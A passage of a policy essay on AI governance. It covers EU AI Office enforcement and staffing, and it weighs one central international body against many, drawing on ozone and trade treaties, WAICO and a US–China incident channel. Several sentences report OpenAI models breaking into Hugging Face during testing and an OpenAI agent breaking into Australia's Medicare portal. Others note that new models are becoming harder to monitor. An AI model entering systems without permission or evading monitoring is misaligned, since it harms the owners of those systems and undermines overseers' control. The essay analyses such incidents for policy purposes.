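The company that uses a chatbot can also have a different supervisor from the company that makes it. If a shop puts the first row's chatbot on its website, the AI Office supervises the maker's duties and the national authority supervises the shop's. Denmark shows how this can go wrong. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, complained in August that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to report it. Since the Omnibus, this is only partly true, because the AI Office can pursue a developer that makes its own model and fails to build the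 required machine-readable mark into what its system generates. But Danish authorities must deal with a person or business that publishes a deepfake without a visible label, and in August Denmark had not decided which authority would do so.

The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so its risks to elections and children now also come under the Digital Services Act, which a separate team in the Commission enforces. Uuk summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments. The Omnibus makes that harder, because one team may use information that the other has collected for its own enforcement only if the company agrees. Putting both jobs in one institution therefore doesn't guarantee that the teams can use each other's information.

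### Staff and enforcement so far

The evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. In late September the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. AI Founders expects the AI Office to mostly react to complaints until then.

The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but sets no figure and leaves funding to the ordinary budget process. The office's new work could leave fewer staff for each company. For example, a staff of 40 would provide eight people for each of five frontier developers, but only 1.6 per company if it also covered 20 large platforms. Other units of the AI Office can share the work, so the actual drop should be smaller, but staffing per company would still fall. The office will also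 be responsible for examining some high-risk systems before sale, though outside organisations will carry out the examinations and the developers will pay for them.

Enforcement has so far consisted of asking companies questions. The requests of 24 August went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose the most serious risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, found the AI Office very cooperative until then, and thinks the requests are a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents in order. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on others' models.

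In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission could later test a model, order changes, take it off the market or fine its maker. That month several campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to take those steps and to check companies' declarations about themselves instead of relying on them.

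The incident that has drawn the most criticism may fall partly outside the AI Office's authority, because OpenAI's models were still under test when they broke into Hugging Face, and the Act generally exempts testing before release. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political family as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. More staff would help with part of that complaint, but neither more staff nor handing the case to a national authority would bring an exempt test within the law.

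### Why the centre was ready first

The AI Office met its deadlines, and most countries missed theirs. The central and national halves of the system differed in at least three other ways, so this result alone does not show that central bodies work better.

Being central helped the AI Office. The Commission could set it up inside an existing directorate, with that directorate's staff, while most countries needed a new law. Two of the three causes of delay, slow parliaments and early elections, could hardly affect an office in Brussels. But the technical standards for high-risk AI were late, as the national governments were, even though they were also produced centrally, by European standards organisations working at the Commission's request.

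National governments met some of the Act's requirements faster than others. By June 2026 all 27 had named their fundamental rights bodies, three times as many as had named both of the other authorities. The rights bodies already existed, so governments only had to list them. Naming a market surveillance authority meant granting new powers, which usually required a law. This suggests that the kind of decision mattered more than the level of government that made it.

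A few dozen people could question the makers of general-purpose models within three weeks because few firms make such models. The same people could not have inspected every hiring tool in Europe. But the number of firms can't account for the missed August 2025 deadline for choosing authorities, because a government can choose one without inspecting anybody.

What happened next probably depended most on which rules were ready. By the time its powers began, the AI Office had a code of practice for general-purpose models and guidelines on which models the rules cover, so it could ask companies specific questions. A national authority that was ready on time could enforce little besides the bans on certain practices until the transparency rules began in August. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit had to wait for standards, so even a fully staffed authority in Dublin or Helsinki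 could have no high-risk rules to apply.

The Act gives governments better evidence about the order in which to introduce oversight than about how many bodies should carry it out. The part that covered few firms and had its rules written early was working before the part that tried to cover everything at once, which is still incomplete. A single authority responsible for the whole Act would also have had to wait for the same standards.

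A fairer comparison will begin on 2 December 2027, when the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect. A program that ranks job applicants will then face the same requirements whoever makes it. The AI Office will supervise the program if a model developer builds it on its own model and sells it, while a national authority will supervise it if a small firm builds it on a model the firm pays to use. The AI Office and the national authorities will still supervise different numbers of firms, but for the first time they will apply the same rules from the same date.

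## One international body or many

The European Union could give one office in Brussels power over chatbots in 27 countries because those countries had already accepted common laws and a common court. Most governments have not, and cooperate through treaties or informal agreements that any of them can stay out of. The number of international bodies therefore depends partly on which governments are willing to join the same one.

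In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp draw on past trade, climate and arms agreements to compare a single umbrella body with a regime complex, a set of overlapping international institutions on one issue with no hierarchy among them. Of their six considerations, political power and efficient participation favour one body, while slowness and the trade-off between breadth and depth count against it. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either, depending on the design.

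### What past treaties suggest

A single body has more influence over its members and over other institutions. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules, which is an advantage only to people who put trade ahead of environmental protection.

Without a central authority, institutions can work against each other for decades. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, which the climate treaties were meant to cut. Governments resolved the contradiction only in 2016, through the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty, which already had a working system for phasing out chemicals. A world environment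 agency therefore wasn't the only possible remedy.

A single body is also cheaper to take part in. There are hundreds of international environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, and poorer countries can't staff them all. In AI, each new organisation has to compete for the same few technical experts.

The strongest evidence against a single body is how long it takes to create or change one. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut among 125 parties. Negotiating time grew faster than the number of parties, though the later round also covered services and patents. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force, a total equal to the time between OpenAI's announcement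 in December 2015 and December 2026.

A central body can also be brittle. Cihon, Maas and Kemp cite the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming itself in the 1990s and companies' undue influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They warn that a weak central body can block better efforts, whereas a regime complex fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. This redundancy argument has the same weakness as before, because one government's refusal to cooperate can disable several institutions together.

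Governments shop for forums much as banks shop for regulators, but governments can also create a new forum. Rich countries that wanted strong patent and copyright protection moved the subject from a UN trade conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over poorer countries' protests. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when they gave up on slow UN weapons talks and won a separate ban, the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

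Separate institutions sometimes coordinate on their own, as the GATT and many regional trade deals did before they came together under the WTO, but that took decades. The three writers concluded in 2020 that a well-designed central body would help, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and suggested watching whether AI bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps.

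### Starting with a few countries

It is hard for a treaty to have both many members (breadth) and demanding rules (depth). Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

To get round this problem, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom proposed in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that the most committed countries start alone with strict rules and admit others as they become willing to accept those rules. In an earlier article they had pointed out that governments often keep their treaties because the treaties require little more than the governments would have done anyway.

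As a simplified example, suppose seven governments want rules on AI testing, and their preferred levels of strictness are 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of ten. Members of an agreement settle on the middle preference, and governments outside it follow their own.

| Members | Agreed strictness | Average across all seven | Laxest government |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven from the start | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
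| The strictest three | 8 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Those three, and the fourth once it has come to prefer 7 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1 |

The small group gives a higher average strictness, and the average rises as the group grows, but the laxest government stays at 1. If the main danger is one reckless developer in one lax country, the broad agreement at 4 protects everyone better, provided the reluctant governments obey it, which they may not. If each of them could veto the rules, the agreed strictness would be 1.

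Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments disappears when a treaty can set different obligations for different members. Another objection to starting with a small group is that countries outside it have no say in rules they may later have to accept, and may build a rival institution instead. Some agreements have also worked by starting broad. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that human rights norms grew in the twentieth century partly because governments began with broad participation and light obligations.

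### How the ozone and trade treaties grew

The Montreal Protocol combined these strategies. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987. It could take effect only when at least 11 parties that together consumed two-thirds of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so a small group could start it, but only if the group included major consumers. The original rules required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by about the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

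Several features of the treaty let it grow in members as well as in strictness:

- Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out.
- Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs.
- Members could tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list without each parliament ratifying the change.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The extra time for poorer countries supports Gilligan's argument, because it made broad membership possible without loosening the rules for the largest users.

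An AI treaty could copy much of this. A few countries host nearly all the leading developers, so a small founding group could matter. Those countries could also refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases they gave up, and DuPont, the largest producer of those gases, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. A government that slowed its AI developers would have no substitute to offer them and would worry about losing a military advantage.

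Trade is an even closer precedent for starting with a minimal core. In the 1940s governments planned an International Trade Organization with a broad mandate that included employment and investment. The GATT was a provisional agreement, mainly on tariffs, meant to serve until the organisation opened. President Truman gave up asking Congress to approve the organisation in 1950, and the GATT lasted until 1995, when its members created the WTO. If governments had insisted on the full design, they would have had neither the organisation nor the agreement. But it took 47 years to get from the GATT to a strong institution, which would be far too long for AI policy.

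The WTO's later history supports the warning about brittleness. Its appeals court needed three judges to hear a case, and the United States refused to approve replacements as judges' terms ended. From December 2019 the court could no longer hear new appeals. The following year, governments that still wanted appeals partly repaired the central institution by setting up an interim arrangement among themselves. This smaller group crossed political blocs and included the European Union and China.

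### The bodies that exist now

More than a hundred institutions deal with AI internationally. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg mapped them in a 2025 study and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe, and little difference in their functions, as summarised in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the institutions that matter most for frontier AI.

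| Body | Members | Main work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN International Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Reports on the evidence | Can't recommend binding rules |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion between governments | Makes no decisions that bind anyone |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founders, led by the United States | Shared methods for testing models | China is outside it |
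| Global Partnership on AI | 44, with the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Principles and research | China is outside it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founders, led by China | Training, access to AI, technical standards | The United States is outside it |
| US–China incident channel | Two | Warnings about serious incidents | Everyone else is outside it |

Chesterman reports that the UN panel first convened in July 2026. The UN can include everyone, but when governments discussed AI at the 2024 Summit of the Future, they had little interest in an ambitious institution and even less money for one.

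Governments launched the network of AI safety institutes, which includes CAISI and its British counterpart, in San Francisco in November 2024, a year after Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The United States and Britain have since renamed their institutes, and "action" replaced "safety" in the title of the 2025 summit.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and it now exists but is still being built. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*,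 2026).

WAICO's founding agreement creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. WAICO will train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds that it will harmonise technical standards. These tasks don't include inspecting developers or stopping a dangerous model, so WAICO competes with Western bodies for members and influence more than with any regulator.

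### Two groups of countries

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote their study in June 2026, a month before WAICO's founding. They coded fifteen international AI instruments, including treaties, declarations, organisations and the EU's AI Act. For each one they scored how strongly its founding text stressed certain principles, then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

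The EU's AI Act scored −2.0 and WAICO, as China then described it, scored +2.0. The UN panel and dialogue together scored 0. The institutions that admit members based on shared values also put more weight on rights and safety. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments made development a central goal, but six of the other seven did. Besides WAICO, only China's 2023 initiative was open to every country and leaned strongly towards sovereignty and development.

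Some of this contrast comes from the formula, which subtracts safety from development, so an institution that stressed both equally would get the same score as one that stressed neither. The UN scored 0 because its safety mark cancelled out its development mark, which was the highest possible. Nobody has yet checked whether a second group of coders would give the same scores. The study also compared a short announcement by China with laws that governments had negotiated line by line.

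Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries that are absent from Western-led bodies, set no political condition for joining, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI.

SESEC lists 37 members of WAICO. Thirteen are African, sixteen Asian, five Latin American or Caribbean and three European, and none belongs to the OECD. This makeup was easy to predict because China had advertised WAICO in those terms, though the organisation says that any state can join. Its overlap with the Global Partnership is more informative. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both, whereas a random selection of 37 of the UN's 193 members would share about eight with the partnership (44 × 37/193).

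Two groups of countries are therefore forming, but they aren't entirely separate. Kenya, a founder of the safety institutes' network, also joined WAICO. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of WAICO's agreement, which commits the organization to supporting the UN.

### Whether governments chose to have many bodies

Geith and colleagues found little specialisation among international AI bodies of the kind where one tests models, another writes standards and another collects incident reports. The bodies differ more clearly in who belongs to them, which suggests that fragmentation mostly results from governments failing to agree rather than from a plan to divide the work.

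Rivalry between the United States and China explains part of this, and US opposition to international regulation explains more. The 22 governments that want a body to monitor AI safety could start one without the others, as Downs and his colleagues advised. But the founders of the ozone treaty used most of the chemicals it controlled, whereas these 22 countries host few of the companies that build the most capable models.

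Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, extended its argument in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He examines how technology changes society, how AI disrupts law and institutions, and how overlapping regimes interact. He doubts that banning AI techniques would work, because most also have harmless uses, and prefers rules about what systems can do. He suggests how to judge whether a set of institutions is effective, resilient and coherent, but deliberately proposes no blueprint.

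Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, praises the book but counts more than 400 uses of the word "we" in it. He objects that "we" hides who would have to act. A reason for the world to want a global institution doesn't give powerful governments and companies a reason to build one. He thinks major international institutions need a crisis, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. He emphasises that a few firms in a few countries decide what to build and when to release it. In the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments made commitments of their own but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

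This is a strong objection to any plan that treats institutional design as the main obstacle, but it goes too far if it implies that governments can't control the companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable a model within days of its release. American export controls also limit which countries can buy the most advanced chips, as Chesterman himself notes. The governments that host frontier developers have power over them, while an international body would have only the power those governments lent it.

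Rival governments have sometimes given an international body such power. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency when it opened in 1957, because neither wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons. They gave up little, since the agency mainly inspected other countries. Inspections of frontier AI would begin with the United States and China themselves, so the precedent is weaker for testing than for tasks where both would gain from knowing about the same dangers.

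The two governments have started on one such task by agreeing in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), although the presidents' Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. In mid-November the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Bessent also said the presidents agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, November 2026, *US,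 China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

### The function that needs one body first

Most oversight of AI doesn't need a world institution yet. Governments can study the evidence in several panels, which may catch each other's mistakes. Separate standards cost companies money, but governments can merge them later. Testing unreleased models requires access to secrets that neither the United States nor China would share with the other's experts. Only a government with authority over the developer can enforce the rules.

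Incident warnings are different, because any country can be the victim. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, a US–China channel would not have helped, because Australia would not have been on it. Linking every pair of the UN's 193 members would require 18,528 channels, while a single office would need 193. The obligation is also light, so requiring every country to accept it would not weaken it much. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which draws on 714 international policy documents, supports this kind of start, recommending cooperation on specific subjects over a comprehensive agreement on broad principles.

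The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident is a precedent. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the explosion on 26 April 1986, and the outside world learned of it two days later, after a Swedish power station detected radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others, and it took effect that October. Governments could move so quickly because they were frightened, the duty was narrow, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to receive the reports.

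An AI version might require a government to give notice when an AI system developed in its territory enters computers in another country without permission. The government would need to report what was affected, when, and how to stop further damage, but could leave out details of the model. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, could host the office that receives these notices. It has nearly universal membership, but the United States might object to giving a UN agency even this much responsibility.

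The main weakness of the idea is that an international office could pass on only what governments had learned from their own developers, who may be slow to notice an incident, as OpenAI was. Sweden could measure the radiation from Chernobyl for itself, but Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only from OpenAI.
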